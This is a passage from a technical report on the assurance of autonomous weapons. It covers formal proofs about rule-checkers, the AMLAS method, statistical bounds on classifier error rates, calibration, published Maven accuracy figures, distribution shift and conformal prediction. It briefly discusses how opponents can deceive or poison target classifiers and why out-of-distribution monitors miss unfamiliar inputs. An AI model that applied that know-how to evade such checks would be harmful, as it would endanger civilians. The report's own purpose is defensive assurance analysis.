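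The main limit on all these proofs comes from a choice that makes them possible. Nobody can model every road, truck and cloud that a drone might meet. Dennis and colleagues therefore replace the requirement that nothing bad ever happens with a requirement about the agent's beliefs:

□¬*bad* becomes □**B**¬*bad*

The letter **B** means "the agent believes". The checker feeds the agent every possible combination of incoming information, whether or not it matches the world, and verifies the agent's resulting choices. The paper states that any guarantees concern "the autonomous system's decisions, not … its external effects".

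For the drone on the road, engineers could prove that the program never permits an attack while its stored value for "hospital nearby" is true. This method cannot prove that the drone never attacks near a hospital, because the stored value may be wrong. The proof also still holds when the farm truck is mislabelled as a tank, because the checker has already examined the resulting combination of values (tank, approved, no hospital). The accuracy of the stored values depends on the classifier, the map and the instruments, which need a different kind of evidence.

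Research on ethical software has mostly avoided this part of the problem. Dennis and Fisher (2018), in *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning*, reviewed the main working systems, including Arkin's governor and their own aircraft agent. They found that the systems in the case studies either interpreted evidence in very simple ways or were given the facts in a convenient form.

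A system with true beliefs that chooses correctly can still produce a bad outcome. In *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (2015), Dennis, Fisher and Winfield studied a robot that tries to stop people from walking into a hole. They checked its decision component with four possible actions, each of which could have any combination of four outcomes, giving 65,536 combinations in all. They proved that the component would accept an action that left a person in the hole only if every other action did too.

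Before that check, Dennis and colleagues had simulated the robot and two people on a five-by-five grid. They could not prove that the people stayed safe, because the hole sometimes lay between the robot and a person. The model checker calculated that the first person never fell in and the second fell in 72 percent of the time, but these probabilities are exact only for the model. In earlier experiments with physical robots, the rescuer had saved at least one of the two in only about 58 percent of runs. Dennis and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to their much cruder simulation, in which the robot could cross the grid in one step.

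### Rules that are consistent but wrong

A proof can show that a program follows its rules, but the rules may be bad. Dennis and Fisher (2024), in *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, describe a mistake of their own. They programmed a smart home to follow the principle of double effect, a doctrine from Catholic theology that, among other things, forbids using a bad consequence as the means to a good one. They gave "people are safe" a value of +10 and "the lights are on" a value of −1, because lighting uses electricity.

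When a fire broke out at night, the home would not evacuate people. They needed light to see their way out, but the doctrine ruled out using the lights because they had a negative value and were a means to people's safety. The rules did not contradict one another, and each looked sensible on its own. Dennis and Fisher argue that many people would have missed the fault, so it is not enough for users to read and approve the rules. The system's developers could not agree on how to fix the fault.

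The sample rule for the road could likewise pass every check described here and still permit an attack on a friendly tank.

Scenarios with agreed answers can expose such faults. In the aircraft work, the researchers gave the agent every combination of four possible landing sites and confirmed that it chose a public road only when no empty field was available. For a weapon, officers and lawyers could write down the right answer for a friendly tank in the area, a hospital missing from the map or a withdrawn approval, preferably before they read the program's rules. The checker could then vary every other condition around each scenario, although this method covers only scenarios that somebody has thought of.

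### The compiler, the hardware and the path to the weapon

A proof about a program's text does not cover everything needed to run it. The checker used for the aircraft agent verifies the agent's source code. However, Luckcuck, Taylor and Farrell (2022) note in *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* that the agent runs as bytecode, a lower-level translation, on a Java virtual machine. For the humanoid robot, the checker worked on a model extracted from the Python program, so the proof did not cover the code the robot ran.

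Even if the rule-checker's source code has been proved correct, a fault in the compiler, which translates that code into machine instructions, could change the result. Researchers have proved some compilers correct, such as CompCert for C, but the processor can still fail and a memory cell can flip from 0 to 1. Designers usually guard against such faults with error-correcting memory, or with two processors that must agree. Physical tests are also necessary. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot for capturing space debris that appeared to meet its requirements in simulation, until tests on a physical testbed exposed the limits of its hardware.

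Every firing signal also has to pass through the rule-checker, because a program that can send the signal directly can bypass the check. *Safe-ROS* (Benjumea, Farrell and Dennis, 2025) describes a verified program that oversees an unverified controller on a wheeled robot for nuclear sites and stops the robot whenever it detects an obstacle within 5 centimetres. The verification also covers how the two parts fit together, but not sensor processing or the software that carries messages between components. A lost or delayed "stop" message could therefore prevent a correct decision from stopping the robot in time.

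A weapon would be safer if it required a positive "permitted" signal for every attack, so that a lost message would prevent the attack. The separate approvals that Blycha and colleagues propose for some classes of attack would add protection, because each officer's check is administered separately and a single compromised component could not authorise force.

### Changing the rules

A proof applies to one version of the rules, and orders change often, such as when a ceasefire line moves or a school becomes a shelter. Even a small amendment can contradict an old rule, so engineers have to rerun the proofs and the scenarios on the whole new set. A 25-second check fits easily into mission planning, but a 76-hour check does not, and a commander under pressure would be tempted to skip it. This is a strong practical reason to keep the rule-checker small.

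The weapon must also load the version of the rules that people approved. An officer can digitally sign the approved file, and the weapon can reject any file that is unsigned, altered or older than the one it has. The weapon should replace all the rules at once, because a mixture of two consistent sets may be inconsistent. It should also record which version it used for each decision.

Under the scheme Blycha and colleagues propose, a change made after review leads to a narrower scope or the loss of authority, but only once the next verification event detects the change. Until then, the weapon could act on altered rules. Checking the signature before every attack would shorten that interval.

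Dennis and Fisher suggest that systems that learn their users' values over time could recheck themselves against standard scenarios and flag any conflict. For a weapon, flagging a conflict would not be enough, and a failed check should block the update.

### Why the proof is still worth having

Proving the logic correct is worthwhile even if most wrongful attacks would come from false inputs to the rule-checker, because logical faults are a separate class of failure, and a proof removes them to the extent that its assumptions hold. A logical fault is present in every weapon that runs the same software, and tests can easily miss it. Twenty true-or-false conditions produce about a million possible cases. If the fault affects only one of them, 1,000 random tests have about a one in a thousand chance of finding it, while an exhaustive check is certain to find it.

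*Using Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (Luckcuck, 2021) recommends the same division of work as the split design, so that fewer components are hard to inspect. The proof also helps investigators after an accident. If the weapon has recorded its conditions and the version of its rules, they can rerun the decision. If the logic is sound, they can then look for the false condition and the component that supplied it.

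## Testing how often the classifier is wrong

Formal verification software cannot check the classifier exhaustively, so testers have to count its mistakes on a sample and argue that the sample resembles the conditions in which the weapon will be used. A poor classifier can look excellent if the sample comes from roads unlike those where the weapon will operate, or consists of thousands of nearly identical video frames.

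### AMLAS, stage by stage

The University of York's method for building that argument is AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems). It runs alongside development and produces an assurance case for the learned component. It has informed defence guidance, including Dstl's guide. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) explains the method using a stop-sign detector for a self-driving car, but its six stages also fit a classifier that looks for tanks on a road.

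The first stage defines what the component must do, before anyone chooses a model. For the car, engineers might ask how many stop signs a careful driver misses per 1,000 miles, then use the number of signs on those miles to set a limit on misses per sign. In the example, the detector must find a sign within 80 metres in 95 percent of video frames, place each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position, and report a sign that isn't there in less than 1 percent of frames. For the drone, a planning staff could start from the number of trucks the drone may wrongly label in a month and the number it is likely to pass.

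In the second stage, engineers turn these requirements into measures that suit a learned model. Paterson and colleagues choose a mean average precision of at least 0.90. This figure runs from 0 to 1 and combines missed objects, false detections and badly placed boxes. The detector must also reach it across four levels each of rain, fog and glare, and three each of ambient light, obstruction and damage to the sign, which makes up to 1,728 combinations. The combined figure is the weakest part of the example, because a good result on one kind of error can hide a bad result on another. The method requires engineers to show that 0.90 satisfies all three original requirements, but for a weapon it would be simpler to test each requirement directly.

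The third stage concerns data, which should be relevant to the place of use, accurately labelled, balanced between classes and complete across the listed conditions. In the example, the images came from Germany, so the team had to remove signs that British roads don't have. The team also added synthetic images of heavy rain because there were too few in the set. For the drone, pictures from a desert range would be a poor match for a wooded valley, and labellers would need training to tell a tank from a self-propelled gun. The team divides the images into development, internal test and verification data. People independent of the developers must collect and keep the verification data.

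Developers then train many candidate models, try them on the internal test data and pick the one with the best balance between false positives and false negatives. They record the reasons for each choice. The chosen model's score on those data is likely to overstate its performance, since a model can come first partly because its weaknesses happened not to appear in the test.

That is why the fifth stage, verification, uses images that the developers have never seen. Testers look for hard but realistic cases, such as a partly hidden sign in fog and poor light. They can also prove mathematically that small changes to a particular image will not change its label. According to Paterson and colleagues, such proofs do not yet scale to the large networks that many industrial applications use, and a small change in pixel values may not correspond to anything on a real road. More usefully, testers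 can increase the fog step by step until the detector fails its requirement, and compare that level with the fog they expect.

The last stage covers deployment. A vehicle's computer often needs a compressed version of the model, which stores its numbers less precisely and may make more mistakes, so engineers repeat the verification tests on the real hardware. After deployment, they keep checking whether the original requirements were right. Use of one hospital system for diagnosing prostate cancer revealed a hazard the designers had not listed, in which the diagnosis was correct but the software marked too little of the diseased tissue.

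Other teams have applied AMLAS to wildfire alerts, emergency braking for pedestrians and software that recommends sepsis treatment. These cases show that engineers can follow the method, but not that the resulting systems have fewer accidents. Paterson and colleagues still consider how to choose precise metrics and how to justify the data requirements to be open questions.

Public work on a naval application is at an earlier stage. *Evaluation of an assurance framework for naval electro-optic-based machine learning applications* (Murali, 2026), a talk by a Thales UK safety engineer, proposes aligning the assurance of ships' electro-optic sensors with AMLAS. Evidence requirements would become stricter as people moved from taking part in each decision to supervising the system. The proposal also includes health monitoring and hazard analysis, both for faults and for use in unsuitable surroundings.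 The published outline contains no test results.

### What a run of clean tests supports

AMLAS requires sufficient test results but does not fix how many are sufficient. Statistics can answer that for a simple case. Suppose a classifier has an unknown error rate *p* and makes no mistakes in *n* independent tests. The chance of such a clean run is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Testers find the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5 percent:

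(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. The result is a 95 percent upper bound on the error rate.

| Independent tests without an error | 95% upper bound on the error rate |
|---|---|
| 30 | about 10% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

Lowering the bound on the error rate by a factor of ten takes ten times as many tests. One error in 300 tests raises the bound to about 1.6 percent, and supporting a 1 percent bound despite one error takes about 470 tests. The tester must fix the number of tests beforehand, because anyone who keeps starting again after a mistake will eventually get a run without one. If developers use the mistakes to improve the model, they need new images for the next test.

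The bound applies only to the kind of object that the testers counted. Suppose 3,000 tests, on 100 tanks and 2,900 other vehicles, produced no errors. The upper bound on the false positive rate is then about 0.1 percent, but the upper bound on the false negative rate is 3 percent because only 100 tanks were tested. If 30 of the other vehicles were farm trucks, the upper bound on the false positive rate for farm trucks is about 10 percent. Testing each of AMLAS's 1,728 combinations of conditions 300 times would take more than half a million images.

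If the error rate were 1 percent or higher, 300 tests without an error would happen at most about one time in twenty. This does not mean that the error rate has a 95 percent probability of being below 1 percent, because that probability also depends on which rates were plausible before the test. Assessors seldom know enough to defend one exact view of those prior rates. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) considers a set of prior views and reports the one that gives the claim least support. It also treats the false positive rate and the false negative rate as two separate unknowns, which suits a weapon much better than one combined rate.

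### Why 3,000 video frames are not 3,000 tests

Video makes it easy to collect many test images. Suppose a drone flies past vehicles 100 times and records 30 frames on each pass. If the classifier makes no mistakes on these 3,000 frames, the formula seems to support an error rate of 0.1 percent.

But frames from one pass have almost everything in common: the vehicle, the light, the background and the angle. If a load of pipes makes a truck look like a tank in one frame, it will probably do so in the next. Statisticians measure this with a correlation ρ, which is 0 if one frame's result tells nothing about another's and 1 if every frame in a pass gives the same result. With *m* frames in each pass, the number of independent tests that the frames are worth is roughly:

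effective tests = total frames / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ)

If the correlation within a pass is 0.5, the 3,000 frames are equivalent to 3,000 / (1 + 29 × 0.5), or about 194, independent tests. They support an error rate of about 1.5 percent, fifteen times the first figure.

Recording more frames from each pass barely helps. With 300 frames per pass, the testers would have 30,000 frames, equivalent to about 199 independent tests. At this correlation, 100 passes can never be equivalent to more than 200 independent tests. To match 3,000 independent tests with 30 frames per pass, the drone would have to make 1,550 passes.

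The formula comes from the statistics of averages, so it is only approximate when there are no errors. Testers also can't measure how errors cluster from a run without any, so they have to assume a value for ρ or take it from other trials. A cautious tester would count each pass as one test, which for 100 passes without errors supports an error rate of 3 percent per pass. Even that rate may be too low if all the passes used the same five trucks on the same afternoon.

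Correlation also affects how engineers should write the requirement. A detector that misses a random 5 percent of frames will almost never miss the same stop sign in ten frames in a row. Another detector might miss one sign in twenty in every frame. Both find signs in 95 percent of frames, as the example from Paterson and colleagues requires, but a car using the second will regularly drive through junctions without stopping. Paterson and colleagues note that the car has several chances to see each sign, but those chances help much less when the failures are correlated. For the drone, a limit of 1 percent of frames could likewise allow the classifier to mistake one truck in a hundred for a tank in every frame. A limit on errors per vehicle would be safer than a limit per frame.

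### Weighting errors by how often each situation arises

Even a large set of independent tests can give the wrong answer if the mix of situations is wrong. Engineers call the expected mix in use the operational profile. It gives the probability of each kind of input, as well as listing which kinds are possible. With invented figures, the same vehicle classifier might perform like this:

| Situation | Error rate | Share of test images | Share of the mission |
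|---|---|---|---|
| Open road, daylight | 1% | 80% | 20% |
| Open road, dusk | 4% | 15% | 30% |
| Vehicle half hidden | 10% | 5% | 50% |
| Weighted total | | 1.9% | 6.4% |

The same classifier is wrong more than three times as often on the mission as in the test. The raw error rate may instead be higher in verification than in use, because AMLAS fills its verification data with difficult cases. Testers should report the error rate for each situation so that a commander can reweight the rates for a different mission.

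How often a language model is wrong can depend on the mix of questions it gets. According to *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026), GPT-4o scored 90.9 percent on one set of reading questions and 55.2 percent on another. A user who took 90 percent of their questions from the first set and the rest from the second could expect about 87 percent correct answers, while a user with the reverse mix could expect about 59 percent.

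The profile itself is uncertain, especially for a weapon with little history. Suppose an army has records of 20 earlier missions in the valley, two of them in fog. For such short records, *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026), which is also about language models, uses the imprecise Dirichlet model to give a range instead of one share. If *m* of the *M* recorded cases are of the kind in question, and *s* expresses how cautious the assessor wants to be, the share lies between *m*/(*M* + *s*) and (*m* + *s*)/(*M* + *s*). With *s* = 2, fog accounts for between 9 and 18 percent of missions. If the classifier errs 10 percent of the time in fog and 1 percent otherwise, its overall error rate lies between 1.8 and 2.6 percent. This range accounts for the short record, but it still assumes that future missions will resemble past ones.

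Ellis, Wigness and Fiondella (2023) argue in *A Mapping of Assurance Techniques for Learning Enabled Autonomous Systems* that accuracy on a test set can inspire too much confidence, particularly for government systems that must work where an opponent is active.

### Weighting errors by their consequences

The weighting depends on how serious each kind of mistake is as well as how often it occurs. For example, two classifiers could each make 20 mistakes on 1,000 vehicles, so that both are 98 percent accurate. The first misses 18 tanks and labels 2 trucks as tanks, while the second misses 2 tanks and labels 18 trucks as tanks. If planners consider a false tank label 100 times as serious as a missed tank, the first classifier's penalty is 18 + 200 = 218 and the second's is 2 + 1,800 = 1,802.

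The U.S. Army's Armaments Center has explored a measure of this kind, a "safety score" that separately weights true positives, true negatives, false positives and false negatives (Schumeg and Werner, 2023, *Summary of DEVCOM AC Work on Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems*). The weights depend on the application, so the score for a classifier that looks for hospitals would weight false negatives heavily.

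To use a weighted score, people must state how bad they think each mistake is, which is better than hiding that judgement in an accuracy figure. But the score also lets gains offset harms. With the weights above, finding 100 more tanks would cancel out labelling one more truck as a tank, a trade few commanders would want to defend. Setting separate limits on the gravest errors avoids this problem, and a score can then help to choose among the classifiers that meet them. Two false positives may also differ greatly in the harm they cause, for instance if one is an abandoned truck and the other a full school bus.

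### The Liverpool reliability model

*Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2022) presents a method that uses the operational profile to estimate the probability that a classifier will mislabel the next input in use. The method is also meant to account for how easily small changes to an image cause errors, which an ordinary test does not measure. The team was led from the University of Liverpool. Dstl funded part of the work, and two of its scientists are co-authors.

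The method rests on an observation about image collections: pictures of different kinds of object differ by at least some minimum amount. If a picture shows a tank, every picture that differs from it by less than that amount should also show a tank. Testers can therefore make many slightly altered copies of a labelled picture without having to label them again. The estimate takes four steps:

1. Divide all possible inputs into regions so small that one label is right throughout each region.
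2. Estimate the probability that an input in use will fall in each region.
3. Generate random inputs within each region and count how many the classifier gets wrong.
4. Multiply each region's error rate by its probability of use, and add up the results.

In symbols, λ = Σ Opᵢλᵢ, where λᵢ is the error rate in region *i* and Opᵢ is that region's share of use. This is the same calculation as in the table for the three road situations, but with many more, much smaller regions. A photograph has too many pixels for anyone to examine every region, so the team compresses each picture into a few numbers, estimates the profile from those, and tests a random selection of regions.

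On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 60,000 small photographs in ten classes, an ordinarily trained classifier got 8.5 percent of the test pictures wrong. The Liverpool method estimated its error rate at 31.5 percent, because small alterations to the pictures often changed its answer. The team also trained a classifier on altered pictures to make it less sensitive to such changes. It got 16.3 percent of the test pictures wrong, but its estimated error rate was only 9.7 percent. The second classifier would therefore be chosen on the Liverpool estimate, despite its lower test accuracy.

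The better choice depends on how pictures vary in use. Dong and colleagues assume that every small alteration within a region is equally likely. Dust, dusk and camera shake alter many pixels together in particular ways, so a classifier that performs badly on random alterations may perform well on these, or the reverse.

In one case study, an underwater vehicle in a simulated water tank had to recognise six objects, including a pipe, an oil barrel and its own docking cage. Training on altered pictures lowered the detector's mean average precision on test images from 0.92 to 0.85, but its estimated reliability still rose. In another, a physical ground robot had to recognise five kinds of traffic sign. The same training lowered its mean average precision from 0.99 to 0.80, and its score for one-way signs from 0.99 to 0.52. Dong and colleagues conclude that such a large loss of accuracy can cancel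 the benefit of robustness. In a third study, of a medical program with eleven inputs, the method's estimate agreed with the result of 100,000 direct random samples.

Results on artificial data are less reassuring. In the team's simplest example, where each input is a point on a square, the classifier got 1.8 percent of test points wrong, but the method estimated 0.5 percent. In another, it got 8 percent wrong and the estimate was 0.8 percent. If the test points follow the operational profile, as the method assumes, the test error is itself a fair estimate and the two figures should be close. One likely reason for the gap is that many regions contain no labelled example. In those regions, the method treats the classifier's most common answer as correct, so a region where the classifier is consistently wrong counts as a success.

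Dong and colleagues acknowledge that one of their assumptions, that the available data match the operational profile, may not hold because developers usually collect balanced data. The estimate also covers only whether the label is correct, not whether the detector places the object correctly, detects it in time or keeps track of it. For now, the method is more convincing as additional evidence when comparing classifiers than as proof that one meets a numerical limit.

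### Calibration and the meaning of a threshold

A classifier is calibrated if its scores match the share of correct labels. Among all the objects that it scores 0.80 as tanks, 80 percent should be tanks, and so on for every other score. In symbols:

P(tank | score = *s*) = *s*

Suppose testers collect 200 objects that the classifier scored above 0.90 as tanks and find that only 150 are tanks. One label in four is wrong. An officer who approved the rule "the object scored above 0.90 as a tank" would naturally take it to mean that the system is at least 90 percent sure, and so would expect at most one label in ten to be wrong.

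Testers can measure the false positive and false negative rates at the chosen threshold instead of treating the scores as probabilities. The 0.90 is then just a setting, and its meaning comes from the rates measured for that version of the classifier. If developers retrain the model, the new version may give 0.90 to much weaker evidence. The rule's text would be unchanged, its digital signature would still be valid and the proofs about the rule-checker would still hold, but the rule would permit attacks on different objects. Approval of a threshold should therefore name the classifier version and lapse when that version changes.

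Developers can correct many poorly calibrated scores after training. A common method, temperature scaling, converts a score into log-odds, ln(*s*/(1 − *s*)), divides by a constant, and converts the result back into a score. Developers choose the constant so that the new scores match the results on images held back from training. With a constant of 2, an old score of 0.95 becomes 0.81, and an object needs an old score of about 0.99 to reach 0.90. The correction brings the scores closer to the classifier's actual accuracy, but it doesn't change how objects rank by score, so it can't make the classifier better at separating tanks from trucks.

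Checking calibration takes data too. If 90 of 100 objects with scores around 0.90 are tanks, the true share could be from about 84 to 96 percent. Scores that are well calibrated on average may still be too high at dusk and too low at noon. Scores calibrated on a test set where one vehicle in ten is a tank will be too high on a road where tanks are much rarer.

Ellis and colleagues recommend that systems also estimate how uncertain each answer is. They distinguish uncertainty due to randomness, which more training data cannot remove, from uncertainty due to ignorance, which it can. A blurred image of a vehicle mostly causes the first kind, and a truck model missing from the training data causes the second. A single score combines both kinds, although a weapon might fly closer if the image is blurred and refer the decision to a person if the truck is unknown.

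### Published error rates for military systems

Armed forces publish very little evidence of how often their classifiers are wrong. The most prominent American system is Maven, a Pentagon programme whose software finds and labels possible targets in satellite and drone images. Human analysts remain responsible for checking its labels. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, a 2026 account by the Washington research institute CSIS, reports that the system helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war in Iran. CSIS also cites an exercise in which about 20 people using the system matched a targeting cell that had drawn on more than 2,000 staff in the 2003 Iraq war. These figures measure output and speed. CSIS says the system can also speed up decisions without loss of rigour, but it gives no recognition error rate that would let a reader check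 this.

The newest public comparison of Maven with human analysts appears to date from 2024. In it, Maven identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time, against 84 percent for analysts working with the Army's 18th Airborne Corps. Maven was trained mostly on desert scenes, and its success rate fell in other surroundings. Computer vision has improved since then, so 60 percent is a poor estimate of Maven's current accuracy, but no published trial gives a better one.

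In October 2021 the same corps's head of AI-enabled targeting, Colonel Joe O'Callaghan, described an earlier test on satellite images covering about 700 square kilometres. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *In DOD Experiments, Target Identification Gets Faster, More Accurate With AI* reports his figures of 44 percent precision for the software alone, about 85 percent for people alone, and more than 95 percent for people who looked where the software indicated. The time needed fell from more than five hours to about one.

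Precision normally means the share of labels that are correct, so more than half of the labels the software produced on its own were wrong. It was still very useful, because an analyst can quickly reject a bad suggestion. An autonomous weapon has no analyst at that point, so the relevant figure for it is 44 percent, not 95. The 60 percent from 2024 doesn't necessarily show progress, since it may measure the share of real objects that the software found instead of precision. Neither set of published figures includes the number of images, the types of target or the mix of conditions, so outsiders can't use them to calculate an upper bound on the error rate or weight them for another mission.

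Human accuracy figures used for comparison need the same care. According to the defence news site Warrior Maven, General John Murray, who led Army Futures Command until 2021, told The National Interest that soldiers succeed close to 70 percent of the time on flashcard tests. These tests measure whether a soldier can name a vehicle from a picture, but in the field the soldier may also have a radio, a map and time to look again.

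More recent trials suggest why a single overall figure would be hard to give. Breaking Defense (2025) describes a U.S. Army division testing target recognition within a new command network. The division's commander said that the system was good at identifying one kind of target and that the next step was to add more kinds and have it tell them apart. When the software identifies a tank with high confidence, a person looks at the image and takes over. Success with one type of target is encouraging, but each added type creates new pairs of vehicles that the software could confuse, and each pair needs its own tests.

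## Unfamiliar scenes, deception and monitoring in use

Testers can reweight a classifier's error rates for a mission with a different mix of scenes, but only if the test included those scenes. If every test image shows summer, for example, reweighting cannot correct for snow. Engineers call any such difference between the test images and those in use "distribution shift".

Training makes the problem worse because a model learns whatever separates the labels in its training images. If most of the tanks stood on sand and most of the trucks on tarmac, the colour of the ground would distinguish them almost as well as the shape of the vehicle. Test images from the same places share this coincidence, so the test does not reveal whether the model relies on ground colour.

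### New conditions, new objects and opponents

Snow, fog or a different camera changes the image without changing the correct label. Fang, Jeon and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Vehicle Detectors for Aerial Imagery to Unseen Domains with Weak Supervision*, list what varies between places in overhead images: weather, street layout, vehicle types, resolution, lighting and camera angle. *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026) notes that the same object may also appear at a different scale or in different surroundings, and that detectors rely on these contextual cues.

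Developers can prepare a classifier for conditions they can list. *Adversarially Robust Abductive Fusion of Pre-trained Transformer-based Perception Models* (2026) uses a synthetic data set of aerial city scenes in rain, snow, fog, dust and falling leaves, with 15 test sets that mix these conditions. Developers can also prepare for a new location, but only if they know where the weapon will be used. Fang and colleagues generated artificial images of the new location and added them to the training data, which raised a standard detection score by 4 to 23 percent over training on the original location alone.

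A new type of object is harder to prepare for. A classifier with only the labels "tank", "truck" and "bus" has no correct label for a combine harvester, and will assign it one of those three unless its designers included a way to reject objects. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025), a review of radar recognition, says that a model in use will inevitably encounter unknown categories, and that current data sets cover few kinds of target.

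Error rates measured on random samples do not predict how a classifier will perform against an opponent who deliberately alters appearances. Suppose a classifier mislabels 1 percent of vehicles in a fair test. Weather causes those errors only by chance, but an opponent who learns which appearances cause them can use those appearances every time. The error rate in use could then approach 100 percent, even with the same classifier on the same road.

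### How far accuracy falls on overhead images

The clearest recent measurements for vehicles use synthetic aperture radar, which images the ground from radar echoes by day or night. Modern networks score about 99 percent on MSTAR, a 1990s collection of radar images of ten military vehicles. In *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, Shaya (2026) blanked out the middle of every image, including the vehicle, and trained a network on the thin frame of ground that was left. The network classified the missing vehicle correctly 73.3 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent for guessing.

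Shaya then used ATRNet-STAR, a newer collection with 40 types of civilian vehicle in five scenes. Shaya trained the network on two simple scenes and tested how well it recognised vehicles in three cluttered ones.

| Part of the image used | Accuracy on the training scenes | Accuracy on new scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 96.8% | 22.8% |
| Background only | 75.6% | 6.9% |
| Square around the vehicle only | 94.7% | 30.8% |

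Removing the background improved accuracy on new scenes by eight percentage points, so the background was causing some of the network's errors. But the network still got more than two-thirds of the vehicles wrong with the background removed, so the background explains only part of the drop in accuracy. The 96.8 percent is slightly inflated, since Shaya used the same held-out images to choose the best version of the network. Training on only two scenes also makes this a severe test, and more varied training would probably reduce the drop. A model already trained on about 180,000 radar images did no better on the new scenes, at 16.8 percent.

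Performance also depends on the angle from which the radar looks down. Networks scored 83 to 89 percent at the single angle they had trained on, but averaged 57 percent at an angle 15 degrees away and 26 percent at 45 degrees. These networks had only 230 images of each vehicle type, so the figures are more useful as a warning about gaps in the data than as a forecast of how a military system would perform.

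Filling most of the gaps in training data can make a classifier less accurate on those that remain. When no vehicle type had training images at the test angle, and the nearest were 45 degrees away, accuracy was 22.4 percent. Shaya then added training images at the test angle for 30 of the 40 types. Accuracy on the other ten fell to 9.0 percent, and the network labeled 89.5 percent of their images as one of the 30. It had apparently learned to associate the angle with those types. A commander who saw good results at that angle would have little reason to suspect the gap.

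Other shifts reduce performance much less. In *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models*, Almansour and Tonguz (2026) trained models to identify the type of place in aerial photographs, then tested them on photographs of the same types of place from another collection. The smallest model's score fell from 98.2 to 84.4 percent, and the best model's fell from 98.8 to 91.5 percent. Because the drops range from 7 to 74 points, engineers can't apply a standard correction to a test result and have to measure the effect of the shift they expect.

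General-purpose models have the same problem. *Do Open-Vocabulary Detectors Transfer to Aerial Imagery?* (2026) tested detectors that search for whatever a user describes in words. The best F1 score on the easiest of four collections of overhead images was 0.53, and performance was worse on collections with tiny or crowded objects.

### Deliberate deception

Researchers have known for years that small changes to an image can lead a classifier to label it absurdly. *The Weapon that Mistook a School Bus for an Ostrich* (Amoroso, Garcia and Tamburrini, 2022) takes its title from one such result. In another, a model labelled a turtle as a rifle. A person would not make these mistakes. An opponent might also corrupt the training data, so that the weapon is faulty before it leaves the factory.

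*ARMOR* (2026) reports that deceiving overhead vehicle detection was nearly as effective in the physical world as in digital tests. This counts against Galliott and Scholz's 2018 argument that the danger outside the laboratory was smaller than press reports suggested. However, the experiment used one model on one street, and the deceiver had access to the model and its training data, which a real opponent might lack.

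The law of armed conflict permits ruses such as camouflage and decoys, so designers must expect them even from an opponent who obeys the law. A change that makes the classifier label a friendly or civilian vehicle as a tank is more dangerous than one that disguises a tank.

Amoroso and colleagues want a person in control as a "fail-safe", because people do not share these particular weaknesses. The argument is sound when the person sees the original image and has time to look at it, but weaker when the person relies on the software's explanation of its decision. In one study they cite, researchers altered a picture of a truck so that the model still labelled it correctly, but the explanation pointed only to the cloudy sky.

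### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

One defence is to score how much each image differs from the training data, and to distrust the classifier's label if the score is high. Some methods calculate this from the classifier's ordinary scores, and others compare the network's internal values with those that training images produce. All of them assume that unfamiliar images produce unusual values, but a new model of truck may produce almost the same values as an old one. Developers can show the software examples of unknown objects, but as *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) points out, the range of possible unknowns is enormous.

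Almansour and Tonguz tried six such methods on the smallest model. When they set each method to judge 95 percent of one kind of image correctly, it misjudged 83 to 88 percent of the other kind. A monitor like this would miss most unfamiliar scenes if set to accept familiar ones, or reject most familiar scenes if set to catch unfamiliar ones. The test was demanding, because the two collections showed the same types of place and the model still labelled most of the "unfamiliar" images correctly. That result also shows that a model can label an image correctly even when the image is unfamiliar.

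Comparing a batch of images with the training data worked better, and detection generally improved as the batch grew from 16 to 32 to 64 images. However, the drone would have to collect the batch first, and consecutive video frames are nearly identical. A batch test also checks the images as a group, so it can reveal that the drone has flown into snow, but a single strange truck among 60 ordinary vehicles would hardly affect the result.

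Some shifts can be detected without a learned detector. Shaya points out that a radar system's viewing angle is always known, so software can compare it with the angles in the training data for each vehicle type and refer the image to an analyst if the gap is large. A light meter and a thermometer allow similar checks. These checks are much easier to verify than a score for how unusual an image is, but they detect only shifts in what an instrument measures.

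### Abstaining when the score is low

A classifier can also abstain, so that the system treats a condition that scores below the threshold as unknown instead of false. This matters most for conditions that block an attack. If a building scores 0.40 as a hospital and the threshold is 0.50, a system that abstains will hold fire, while one that treats the condition as false will let the attack continue.

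Developers can attach a guarantee to abstention. They take labelled images that they kept back from training and look for a threshold λ such that, with a stated confidence,

P(label is correct | score ≥ λ) ≥ 1 − α

Here α is the acceptable error rate among the labels that the system uses. Mehrtens, Bucher and Brinker (2025), in *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification*, recommend this approach for choosing which predictions to trust. It needs enough labelled images above the threshold, so a stricter guarantee takes more data.

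The guarantee assumes that future images resemble the labelled ones, and abstention in general assumes that the score drops when the classifier is wrong. Unfamiliar objects can violate both assumptions. Shaya warns that a gap in the training data leads to a confident identification of the wrong vehicle. That experiment counted labels and did not report scores, so it does not show that the wrong identifications were confident. However, a model that gives an unknown object a high score will not abstain on it.

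### Conformal prediction and its guarantee

Conformal prediction replaces the single label with a set of labels that should contain the correct one at a chosen rate, say 90 percent. A simple version works like this:

1. Developers collect 99 labelled images that the classifier has not trained on, called the calibration set.
2. For each image, they record the score that the classifier gave to the correct label.
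3. They sort these scores from highest to lowest and take the 90th. Suppose it is 0.30.
4. For a new image, the system returns every label that scores at least 0.30.

If a vehicle scores 0.55 as a tank, 0.35 as a truck and 0.10 as a bus, the set is {tank, truck}. A rule-checker could require the set to contain only "tank".

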